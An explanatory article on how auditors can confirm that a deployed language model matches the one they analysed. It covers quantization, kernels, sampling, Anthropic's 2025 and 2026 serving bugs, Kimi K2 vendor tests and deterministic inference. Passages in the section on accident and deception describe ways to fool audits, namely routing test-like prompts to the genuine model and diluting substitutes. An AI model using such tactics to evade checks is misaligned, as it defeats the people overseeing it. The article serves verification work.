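# How auditors can confirm that the AI model they analysed is the model in service

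## What auditors analyse, what users receive, and how the two have differed

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People audit these models before and after they go on sale. They measure how often a model gives dangerous help, or check whether its behaviour changes when a prompt looks like a test. Interpretability researchers try to explain how the computation inside the network produces an answer. The *analysed model* is the particular copy that any of these people study, together with the software and chips it runs on. Users get their answers from the *served model*, which is the whole production system: weights, software, hardware, sampling settings and routing. The *provider* runs the served model. The *auditor* is whoever checks claims about it, whether a regulator, a customer, an academic or a safety team inside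 the company.

The system an auditor analyses may not match the one users receive. An auditor may have research software and a handful of GPUs (graphics processors), while a large provider has many thousands of chips, sometimes of several makes, and a commercial incentive to reduce the cost of each answer. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), a paper on undisclosed steering of deployed models, distinguishes a model audit, which covers the behaviour of one checkpoint (a saved set of weights), from a deployed-system audit, which also covers everything around the checkpoint. One checkpoint can behave differently across providers, regions, user groups, product tiers and dates. More worryingly for auditors, a provider can configure two different checkpoints so that their outputs look alike.

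### From the weights file to an answer

The *weights* are the learned numbers that, together with the architecture, define the network. They are stored as ordinary but very large files. Further training changes them, and the weights in service can also change if someone mistakenly deploys another version's files under the same product name.

Serving software then loads the files into the chips' memory. At this point or earlier, many providers apply *quantization*, which stores the numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time but changes their values slightly. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI tuned its Kimi K2 Thinking model to work in 4-bit integers, the files came to 594 gigabytes, against about a terabyte for the earlier K2 Instruct, and output speed roughly doubled, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI.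 Moonshot trained and released that compressed version itself. A hosting company that compresses another developer's weights on its own initiative serves numbers that the developer never released and may never have tested.

A model can also load incorrectly without anyone noticing, on the auditor's side as easily as on the provider's. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) describes an audit of whether text later in a sequence can affect a model's results at earlier positions, which it should not. On three models, the audit nearly reported a clean verdict when the loaded copy was degenerate and would not have shown a fault of any kind. Any audit that draws a conclusion from the absence of a signal has this weakness. The remedy was a positive control, in which a known fault is planted in the same loaded copy and a clean verdict is accepted only if the test detects that fault.

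The *computation graph* is the network written out as operations, such as matrix multiplications, and the data passed between them. Research code usually executes the graph roughly as the network's designers wrote it. Production software rewrites it, merging neighbouring operations and splitting large ones across chips. These rewrites are supposed to leave the function the network computes unchanged. Many are made automatically by a compiler, the program that translates the graph into instructions for a chip.

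Each operation, or group of merged operations, then runs as a *kernel*, a low-level program for a particular type of chip. A provider with three types of chip needs three sets of kernels. An auditor may have none that work. *The Mask Is Not the Model* lists three checkpoints that its audit could not load on commodity hardware because they depend on compiled kernels that exist only for GPUs. The paper uses this to argue for certificates from the party that releases the model, although these would not provide the outside check that some people want.

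In the arithmetic below the kernels, chips round intermediate results. The rounding depends on the order of the additions, so the results of two correct runs can differ in their last digits. These differences pass through the *activations* (the intermediate values inside the network) to the *logits* (its final scores for each possible next token).

Sampling turns logits into a token. If $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the software computes

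$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

and draws a token at random from these probabilities. The temperature $T$ controls how much the draw favours the leading candidates. Top-k sampling discards all but the $k$ highest-scoring tokens first. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches $p$. The random seed fixes the draw, so with a given seed this stage is deterministic, but as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, point out, small numerical noise in the logits can still tip it to a different token.

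Providers change these settings freely and seldom document them. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a method for testing commercial endpoints using only the text they return. The method had to account for presence penalties, which lower the score of any token that has already appeared, because the model developer's own endpoint applied one of about 1.5. Without that adjustment, the test would have wrongly indicated that the developer was not serving its own model.

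A good deal of other software surrounds the network. A chat template converts the conversation into one sequence of tokens. The provider usually puts a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, before the user's text. A router picks the server, and sometimes the model. Filters examine the request or the answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes small classifier models that screen requests to Claude Fable 5. When one detects a restricted biology task, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5's classifiers read memory, search results and files as well as the latest message, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch.

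Anthropic tells users about these switches, but providers have not always done so. According to Tech Jack Solutions' summary of press reports, Fable 5's safeguards degraded answers to flagged queries for two days after its June 2026 launch, with no notice to the developers who sent them, until Anthropic replaced this practice with a visible fallback. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI acknowledged that its cybersecurity checks were rerouting some users away from that coding model while it was still only planning to add notifications.

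Even when a provider is honest, one model name may refer to more than one set of weights. *CertClaim* (2026), a proposal for checking coding services, lists what the provider controls: the weights, sampling configuration, reasoning mode, numerical format, and system prompts and other added context. The auditor controls the requests and sees only what any customer would receive. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that organisations record the runtime configuration of each deployment alongside the approved model version, so that a reviewer can later reconstruct what was in service.

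### Four meanings of "the same model"

People who say the served model is "the same" as the analysed one may mean any of four things, and much of the disagreement about evidence comes from switching between these meanings.

The simplest standard is *identical bytes*, meaning the two weights files agree in every bit. Anyone who has both files can confirm this in minutes by comparing their hashes, which are short values computed from the files. The comparison does not check the software that reads the files. Requiring the outputs to be identical byte for byte as well is a much stricter standard.

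Two systems compute *the same mathematical function* if, with exact arithmetic, they would map every input to the same logits. Their files can still differ in nearly every byte. For example, shuffling the units in one layer and the matching connections in the next changes the file but not the function. Karvonen and colleagues rely on this sense when they count runs on different GPUs, or with the work split differently between chips, as correct, because the calculations are algebraically equivalent and differ only in the order of additions.

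*Outputs within a tolerance* means that the served outputs differ from those of a trusted copy by no more than a set amount. The auditor chooses a statistic $S$ that grows with the difference and a threshold $\tau$, and objects when $S > \tau$. Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold by running implementations that everyone accepts as honest and measuring how much their outputs vary. The result therefore depends on the choice of implementations.

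*The same distribution of outputs* allows for randomness. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, state it as a hypothesis to test:

$$P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x) \quad \text{for prompts } x \text{ drawn from } \pi$$

Here $P_{\text{spec}}$ is the distribution of answers from the advertised model, $P_{\text{actual}}$ is the distribution from whatever is really running, and $\pi$ is the mix of prompts that matters to the user. The choice of $\pi$ is important because a test on one mix of prompts gives no assurance about another.

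The hypothesis is also too strict for commercial services, since an honest provider that uses an unusual temperature or a default system prompt violates it. *API-TAIL* therefore replaces the single reference with a set $\mathcal{C}$ of legitimate configurations, and counts a provider as honest if at least one of them would produce its answers. *CertClaim* similarly writes the authorised deployments into the claim. Both approaches require someone to decide which configurations or deployments to include.

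Identical weights, run by correct software, compute the same function. On ordinary chips, the same function produces close logits, and close logits usually give a similar distribution of text. None of these inferences holds in reverse, so similar text does not show that the weights are identical. Two networks could produce indistinguishable text through different internal computations. The difference would hardly matter to someone who bought a translation service, but it would matter a great deal to an interpretability researcher who had made a claim about those computations.

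### Accident and deception

Cai and colleagues note that a provider may serve the wrong model intentionally or unintentionally. In most of their intentional cases, the provider is cutting costs, for example by serving a 70-billion-parameter model in place of a 405-billion-parameter one, or a heavily quantized copy in place of the original. Load balancing falls somewhere between intentional and unintentional substitution, as when a provider routes requests from a busy system to a variant with spare capacity without telling the customer.

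The distinction matters because an accident, such as a faulty kernel, corrupts answers to auditors and customers alike, so an auditor who runs enough benchmark questions should eventually notice it. A dishonest provider can compare incoming prompts with known benchmarks, send anything that resembles a test to the genuine model, and serve everyone else a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues call this benchmark evasion. It defeats any check that relies on fixed, recognisable prompts, however sensitive the check is.

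Dilution is another option. If the provider answers a fraction $p$ of requests with the genuine model and the rest with a substitute, the auditor sees the mixture

$$P_{\text{mixed}}(y \mid x) = p\,P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x) + (1-p)\,P_{\text{alt}}(y \mid x)$$

and as $p$ approaches 1 the mixture becomes hard to tell from the real thing. A careful cheat would also raise $p$ whenever the traffic looked like an audit. Providers can withhold evidence as well: after researchers showed how to reconstruct a model's full logits through one feature of commercial interfaces, several companies removed or restricted it. That may have been sensible protection of trade secrets. It still left auditors with less to work with.

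Conversely, a check can detect a substituted model but miss errors in running the correct one. For example, if trustworthy hardware reports the hash of the weights in memory, auditors can tell when a provider has loaded a cheaper model, but not when a compiler bug is corrupting the results of the correct weights. The two problems can look the same from the outside, as Anthropic's customers discovered in 2025.

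### August and September 2025 at Anthropic

Anthropic serves its Claude models through its own interface and the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The models run on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The company holds these implementations to what it calls strict equivalence standards. In August 2025 users began to complain that answers had become worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* recounts that by the end of the month people were speculating that the company was throttling the service or had quietly changed the models.

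Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) denied that the company ever lowers quality because of demand or server load, and traced the complaints to three overlapping bugs.

| Fault | Layer | Models and dates | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers configured for a longer context | Routing | Sonnet 4, from August 5 | New routing logic on September 4; rollout complete on September 18 |
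| Wrong configuration on TPU servers | Runtime software, around the kernels | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, August 25–28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 | Rollback on September 2 |
| Compiler fault in approximate top-k | Compiler and kernel, within the sampling step | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, from August 25 or 26 | Rollbacks on September 4 and 12; exact top-k in its place |

The routing error came first. Anthropic was preparing servers that could accept a context (the text a model can take in at once) of a million tokens, and some ordinary short requests to Sonnet 4 were sent there by mistake. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine load-balancing change misrouted more short requests, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%. Some users were affected much more than others because routing was "sticky", so a user whose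 first message went to the wrong servers was likely to have later ones sent there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. The share peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, where an auditor would have had almost no chance of seeing the fault.

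On August 25, the misconfiguration of the TPU servers let a performance optimization assign high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer. People who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the replies, and programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic did not name a specific kernel, so this bug's position in the table is approximate.

The compiler fault has the longest history. Anthropic's models computed token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but a TPU's vector units work natively in 32 bits. A flag that is on by default lets XLA, the compiler that produces the TPU's instructions, raise some operations to 32 bits for speed. Two operations that had to agree on the most probable token could therefore run at different precisions and disagree, and that token was sometimes dropped from the candidates. Anthropic noticed the symptom in December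 2024, at temperature zero, and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the sampling code, fixed what they believed was the root cause, and removed the workaround.

The patch had been masking a worse bug in approximate top-k, the operation the software used to find the most probable tokens quickly. The approximation should cause errors only among the least probable candidates, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. When Anthropic published the short program its engineers had written to reproduce the bug, it noted that the program gave correct results on an ordinary CPU. An auditor who had obtained the exact sampling code and run it on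 a laptop would therefore have found nothing wrong. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled that model back as a precaution.

Later accounts tend to conflate the two TPU bugs. For example, Karvonen and colleagues attribute the stray Thai and Chinese characters to the missing top tokens, but Anthropic traced them to the server configuration.

Anthropic used benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, its engineers made spot checks, and new code went first to a small "canary" group of users, but these checks missed the problem. Anthropic said this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted token in the middle of an answer may not change the final score. The evaluations were also noisy, and Anthropic admitted that it had relied on them too heavily.

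A rough calculation shows how small an effect the misrouting would have had on a benchmark score. If a model scores 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the standard error from chance alone is about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted and all of them are answered incorrectly, the score drops by less than one point. Even if 16% are misrouted and accuracy on those requests falls by ten points, the overall score drops by only 1.6 points.

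The remaining reasons were organisational. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so together they looked like random decline. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, so they often could not examine the failures users described. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody at first connected them with a routine load-balancing change. Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the true production systems, the only place where a routing error can show up. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), thought this was the wrong lesson. He was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code, and by the plan to rely even more on evaluations. His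 complaint is fair for the top-k bug, although a unit test would have failed only on the right chip and with the right batch size.

For the two TPU faults, at least, a comparison of weights files would have found perfect agreement.

### Kimi K2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Code

When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can serve the model, and the results vary. Moonshot AI received so many complaints about other companies' versions of its Kimi K2 model that it built a test. The test sends 4,000 requests to each vendor and records when the model calls a tool, meaning that it asks outside software to run a search or some code. Precision $P$ is the share of the vendor's tool calls that Moonshot's official service also made, recall $R$ is the share of the official service's calls that the vendor also made, and the similarity score is $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. Karvonen and colleagues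 report that some vendors scored only 61–72%.

Those figures look worse than they are, because the model samples at random and its output varies between runs, so 100% is not attainable. In a November 2025 retest, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* repeatedly compared the official service with itself and got an average of 84% for one version of K2 and 76% for K2 Thinking. Moonshot therefore set the pass marks at 80% and 73%. Some vendors still fell well short on the first version. Groq scored 69.5%, while Nebius scored 50.6% and made about half as many tool calls as the official service. Groq's calls were all correctly formatted, but it made them at the wrong moments.

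vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of running K2 on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, shows how far serving software alone can account for such gaps. The first attempt produced 218 successful tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. The template code omitted the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued with plain text. Empty messages in the history became fragments of program syntax in the prompt. A parser discarded valid calls whose identifiers had a slightly unexpected form. Correcting the templates, without changing the weights, raised the similarity score to 83.6%, about what the official service scores against itself.

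Validation still failed for 318 of the calls, including some that named tools the request had not offered. Moonshot's own service prevents this with a component that restricts which tokens the model may produce, and it also tidies up identifiers before the model reads them. The reference in this test was therefore also a complete served system, with parts that are not included in the downloadable weights. By 2026 Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* described differences between official and third-party services as widespread and attributed a significant portion of the anomalies users had reported to wrong sampling settings.

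Meta chose to submit one version of Llama 4 Maverick to LMArena and release another. LMArena ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. At the launch in April 2025, a Meta executive advertised a score of 1417 there for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025), but developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version. LMArena said in a statement, also quoted by Willison, that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model optimized for human preference, and it added the public version to the ranking separately. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the customised version gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. The public version appeared in 32nd place, according to a post cited in Tech Edition's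 *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025), which attributes the difference to fine-tuning, and therefore to the weights.

Whether this counts as deception is arguable. Despite its title, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that the entry's name included the word "Experimental" and that no rule specifically forbade customised models. But there was no notice that the score did not belong to the model people could download.

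A year later, Claude Code's quality fell because of changes outside the model's weights and kernels. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, lists three changes. On March 4 the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. On March 26 it shipped code meant to discard old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug discarded reasoning on every later turn as well, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. On April 16 it added a system prompt instruction limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic reported that the changes did not affect the public programming interface or the inference layer, which runs the model. Someone auditing Claude Opus 4.6 through that interface would therefore have missed the problems that Claude Code's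 users were having.

Testing missed these faults as well. Several weeks of internal tests found no regression from the prompt instruction. The 3% drop appeared only later, in a broader set of evaluations run with individual lines of the prompt removed. Many employees were using a different build from the public one, and one of Anthropic's remedies was to have more of them use the public build. The faults aroused suspicion, as they had in 2025. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported rampant speculation that the company was rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic replied that the causes were technical and that it had documented them in full, but its customers had no way to check this.

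### Six kinds of evidence, three disputes

Proposals for closing this gap fall into six groups. The first would make outputs reproducible bit for bit by anyone. The second would only test the service from outside and compare distributions of answers. The third would replay recorded requests on a reference implementation, a trusted version of the software, and accept differences within a tolerance. The fourth, favoured by compiler researchers, would test or prove that the two implementations compute the same function. The fifth is hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about which weights and software it has loaded. The sixth is cryptographic proof, which aims to show that an answer came from a particular set of weights without requiring trust in the chip.

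Their advocates disagree about how much numerical difference an auditor should accept, since a tolerance wide enough to pass every honest operator's deployment may also pass a dishonest operator's. They also disagree about whether findings about a network's internals still hold after the small changes that quantization and new kernels cause. Finally, they disagree about what could tie an audit to the answers that users receive months later, when the operator may have changed any layer of the system.

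## The view that outputs should be reproducible bit for bit

If serving software always produced the same bits from the same input, an auditor could check an answer without statistics. The auditor would re-run a recorded request on a reference implementation and see whether the two results were equal. Karvonen and colleagues, whose own method tolerates small differences, agree that one re-run is enough when the model, the software and the type of chip are all fixed.

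Requiring outputs to match exactly leaves no tolerance to argue over or exploit. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) warns that a malicious provider might hide harmful changes in what looks like numerical noise. It adds that nobody has shown that the usual tolerances hold up against someone trying to exploit them.

The check would also be very sensitive, because a correct server would never produce a mismatch, so a single one would be enough to reveal a fault. Anthropic's 2025 routing error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Suppose every misrouted answer had differed from the reference in at least one bit. An auditor who replayed $n$ requests drawn at random from real traffic would have caught at least one with probability $1-(1-0.008)^n$, which reaches 99% at 574 requests. On Vertex AI, where the share stayed below 0.0004%, the same probability would have required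 over a million requests.

The provider could keep the logits secret and publish only their hash, which the auditor would compare with a hash of the replayed logits. This works only if the two sets of logits are identical, because even a slight difference produces a completely different hash.

Ordinary serving software does not reproduce outputs bit for bit, even at temperature zero, where the sampler always takes the most probable token.

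### Rounding and server load

Chips store most of a network's numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay that the AI company published in September 2025, explains the consequences with three decimal digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which needs five digits, so the machine keeps 1250. The missing 3.4 does not come back later:

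$$(1230 + 23.4) - 1230 = 20, \qquad (1230 - 1230) + 23.4 = 23.4$$

Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, so the grouping of the terms affects the result. Horace He, who wrote the essay, added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers, all of them tiny.

A neural network multiplies matrices, and each entry in the product can be a sum of thousands of terms. A large GPU has more than a hundred cores to share this work. One core can add up all the terms, or five cores can each add a fifth of them and a last step can combine the five subtotals. Both methods are correct, but their answers will often differ in the last digits.

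Many engineers blamed the variation on a race between cores. Some kernels use an "atomic add", in which each core adds its subtotal to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The order of addition then depends on which core finishes first, so running the same program twice can give different results. Thinking Machines Lab accepts that such kernels exist but argues that they don't explain the behaviour of language models. The forward pass, which is the computation from input tokens to logits, normally contains no atomic adds. The lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got the same bits every time. A server that receives the same set of requests twice will return identical results, a property known as *run-to-run determinism*.

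What changes is the set of requests. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and a fast kernel divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. He multiplied a single row by a matrix, then multiplied the same row as part of a batch of 2,048. The answers differed by as much as 1,669, in an extreme case where very large terms nearly cancel. A kernel is *batch-invariant* if this cannot happen. If $F(X)_i$ is the result for request $i$ in batch $X$, the condition is

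$$x_i = x'_j \;\Rightarrow\; F(X)_i = F(X')_j \quad \text{bit for bit}$$

for any two batches $X$ and $X'$, whatever their sizes and whatever else they contain.

A model's answers can change with the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. Users cannot see that load, so the answers look random to them even though every kernel is deterministic. The same is true of servers that run on CPUs or TPUs.

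He measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He asked it 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", and got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". After such a split, the model is continuing different texts, so the answers diverge further.

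### Three operations with a fixed order

Most operations in a network act on each number separately and cause no trouble. He had to rewrite three that add numbers together.

RMSNorm rescales each token's list of activations $x_1, \dots, x_d$ to a standard size, using learned weights $w_i$:

$$y_i = w_i \, \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}$$

Normally one core computes the whole sum for one token. When a batch has fewer tokens than the chip has cores, some cores would be idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores, which changes the order of the additions. The simplest batch-invariant kernel leaves the extra cores idle. Small batches finish quickly anyway, so the loss of speed is tolerable.

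In matrix multiplication, the kernel cuts the output into tiles and gives each tile to one core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep a large GPU busy, so fast libraries also split the sums, a technique called split-K. They may also switch to a different instruction on the tensor cores, the GPU's dedicated matrix units, and each instruction can add numbers in a different order. For every batch, He used the same tile size and instruction, and lost about 20% in speed compared with NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested He's kernels on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found a loss of 63%. They attributed this to the missing split-K and to newer chip features that the kernels did not use.

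Attention, the operation that draws information from all earlier tokens, is the hardest of the three. The server stores the vectors it needs from those tokens in the KV cache, and the order of addition must not depend on how many tokens are already cached. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens arrived together, they would fill exactly four blocks, and the subtotals would be different. He's version avoids this by writing the new tokens into the cache first and then treating everything as one sequence.

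Generating text poses a further problem because each sequence adds only one token at a time, so the kernel has to split the cache among cores to keep them busy. The usual method chooses the number of pieces based on what the chip needs at that moment and divides the cache evenly, so 1,000 entries might become four pieces of 250. Horace He instead fixed the size of the pieces and let their number vary, so 1,000 entries become three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

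With the new kernels in place, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

When the temperature is above zero, the random choice of each token must also be repeatable. In September 2025, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source serving program, and described a sampler that derives its randomness from a seed sent with each request.

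### The price, and ways to reduce it

He's speed test used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU. A batch of 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to about 34% and recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

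On a busy server, delays accumulate in the queue, so waits can grow by more than the average slowdown suggests. Gond and colleagues found that, at 18 requests a second, SGLang's deterministic mode raised the median wait for a complete answer from 2.84 seconds to 10.6. The mode also applies to a whole batch, so when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a reproducible answer, output for all eleven fell from 931 tokens a second to 415.

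An alternative, LLM-42, lets the fast kernels run and corrects their output afterwards. The server generates a few dozen tokens as usual and holds them back. It then recomputes them together in a pass of fixed shape, which keeps the order of addition fixed too. If the tokens agree, the server releases them. If not, it keeps those before the first disagreement, takes the recomputed token at that point, and continues from there. It also overwrites the KV cache with the recomputed values so that the old rounding differences can't affect later tokens. The method works because disagreements are rare. Even in the worst workload, the server had to regenerate only 11% of tokens. When one request in eleven had to be reproducible, the server produced 911 tokens a second, within 3% of normal.

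LLM-42 depends on position invariance, a property of most existing kernels. A position-invariant kernel gives a request the same result wherever the request sits in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. *CoRun* (2026) uses this property more directly by padding batches to fixed shapes, which avoids rewriting every kernel. *BlockLock* (2026) likewise fills every generation batch to 256 slots with dummy entries, which wastes computing power when few people are using the service.

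Gond and colleagues list safety audits among the uses for LLM-42's per-request switch for reproducibility. But if only flagged requests are reproducible, a provider that might cheat can see which answers somebody may check, and auditors cannot replay ordinary traffic. The provider would have to make every answer reproducible. LLM-42 can do that too, and it was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of the workloads tested.

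*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its model of that name, is the best evidence that the overhead can be greatly reduced. It describes batch-invariant kernels throughout training and serving, with what it calls minimal overhead. For attention, DeepSeek wrote two kernels that add in the same order. One handles a whole sequence on a single core, and the other spreads a sequence over several cores to finish leftover work quickly. The company also replaced cuBLAS with its own library, gave up split-K in most cases, and tuned the result until it matched or beat split-K in most major scenarios. Gond and colleagues had called batch-invariant computation "fundamentally over-constrained". DeepSeek's experience suggests that much of the overhead they measured came from unoptimised kernels, although few companies could put as much engineering into the problem.

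DeepSeek did this to make training easier to debug and to make training and serving agree. Other developers have similar reasons, so the tools have spread without pressure from auditors. vLLM's deterministic mode at first supported only two recent series of NVIDIA GPUs. Its documentation, *Batch Invariance*, now covers NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips and lists dozens of tested models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* includes an example with a mixture-of-experts model, a type that the 2025 version of SGLang's deterministic mode could not handle. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a proposal for reproducible AI systems, concludes that bit-exactness is a "tractable engineering problem" and not a fundamental limit.

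Batch-invariant inference is still unfinished, however, and vLLM labels its mode a beta. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) retested vLLM's first implementation and found that none of the small models tested was batch-invariant on the machines used. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by an engineer who writes as monishver11, describes a later vLLM test that passed on most hardware but failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4. AI-written kernels are a newer problem. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) checked 83 released kernels and related artifacts from work on AI agents that write GPU code, and confirmed violations of batch invariance in 19. Requiring invariance for acceptance while the agents were working raised the pass rate from 68% to 92% and kept most of the speed. For image generators, *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found no evaluation of any equivalent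 fix.

### Different chips, and different numbers of chips

Batch invariance applies to one type of chip running one version of the software. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or a new release of PyTorch, the software library the model runs on, may change the output bits. A large provider uses several generations of hardware at once.

Tensor cores are a large part of the problem. A single instruction multiplies two small blocks of numbers and adds up the products, in an order that is fixed by the chip's circuitry and that NVIDIA does not fully document. Badash and colleagues worked out the order by feeding in large numbers that cancel, along with a tiny one that is lost to rounding unless the chip adds it at the right moment. On Ampere chips such as the A100, the circuit adds eight products to the running total and then adds the next eight. On newer Hopper chips such as the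 H100, it adds all sixteen in one step and keeps an extra bit of precision. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) also reports that results for this instruction differ between generations. A kernel that issues the same instructions in the same order can therefore return different bits on an A100 and an H100.

Auditors have fewer tools for reproducing outputs on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. vLLM and SGLang don't list either chip among the hardware for their deterministic modes. Researchers have published software models of NVIDIA's matrix units, and *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) provides them for AMD's. The TPU compiler can also change the precision of some operations, as happened in Anthropic's 2025 sampling fault.

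Splitting a model over several chips also changes the order of addition. In tensor parallelism, the usual arrangement within one machine, each of $C$ chips holds a slice of a layer's weights. For some layers, every chip computes part of each sum and the system then adds the parts:

$$XW = \sum_{i=1}^{C} X_i W_i$$

A different $C$ groups the terms differently. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics problems in twelve configurations, with one to eight chips and three batch sizes. Ordinary software produced twelve different outputs per problem, and batch-invariant kernels reduced the average only to about eight.

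Their remedy arranges each sum as a fixed binary tree. With eight terms, the order is always

$$\big((a_1+a_2)+(a_3+a_4)\big)+\big((a_5+a_6)+(a_7+a_8)\big)$$

One chip can do the whole calculation, or two chips can each compute one of the large brackets and add the results at the end. The result is the same bit for bit either way, and all twelve configurations gave identical outputs.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to reproduce exactly than other models. In each layer, a small router sends every token to a few of the many subnetworks, called experts. When the router's choice is close, a rounding difference can change it and send the token through different weights, which is why Zhang and colleagues consider numerical mismatch much more severe in these models. Some systems also limit how many tokens an expert can accept from one batch. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the experts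 a token uses can then depend on which other requests are in the batch. This would happen even with exact arithmetic, so fixing the order of additions can't prevent it, and the provider has to change the routing rule.

Three projects have tried to produce identical bits on different processors. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepOps, a library of reproducible operators. In matrix multiplication, RepOps computes the entries of the output in parallel but adds the terms of each entry in sequence. This gives the same bits on any chip that follows the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic. Adding in sequence rules out the low-precision tensor-core instructions that make modern GPUs fast, and the library supports only 32-bit numbers. *Verde* reports slowdowns relative to ordinary 32-bit software. Commercial services mostly use 16 bits or fewer, so their slowdown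 would be larger.

*Hawkeye* lets the provider keep its existing kernels. Badash and colleagues wrote a simulator that imitates the tensor cores on an ordinary CPU, and it matched the real chips on all 100,000 random blocks in each test. The auditor has to do the extra computation. An 8-billion-weight model has about as many weights as 480 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, so at the speeds they measured on an Apple desktop processor, replaying the matrix products for one 4,096-token conversation would take five to seven hours. The simulator does not yet cover attention or run a complete model. A full replay would also have to follow the order in which the provider's kernels combined the blocks.

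*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) replaces floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic. Integer addition is exact, so the order of additions does not affect the result, and the same language model produced logits with the same hash on an ARM processor and an x86-64 one. But converting a model to integers alters it slightly. The integer and floating-point versions had the same most probable token at 509 of 512 positions. Even if an auditor could reproduce the integer model's outputs exactly, they would still need other evidence that findings about the original model applied to the integer version.

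| Approach | What can vary without changing the bits | Measured cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tree (Zhang and colleagues) | Batch size and number of chips | 22–63% more time per answer | Does not fix differences between GPU generations |
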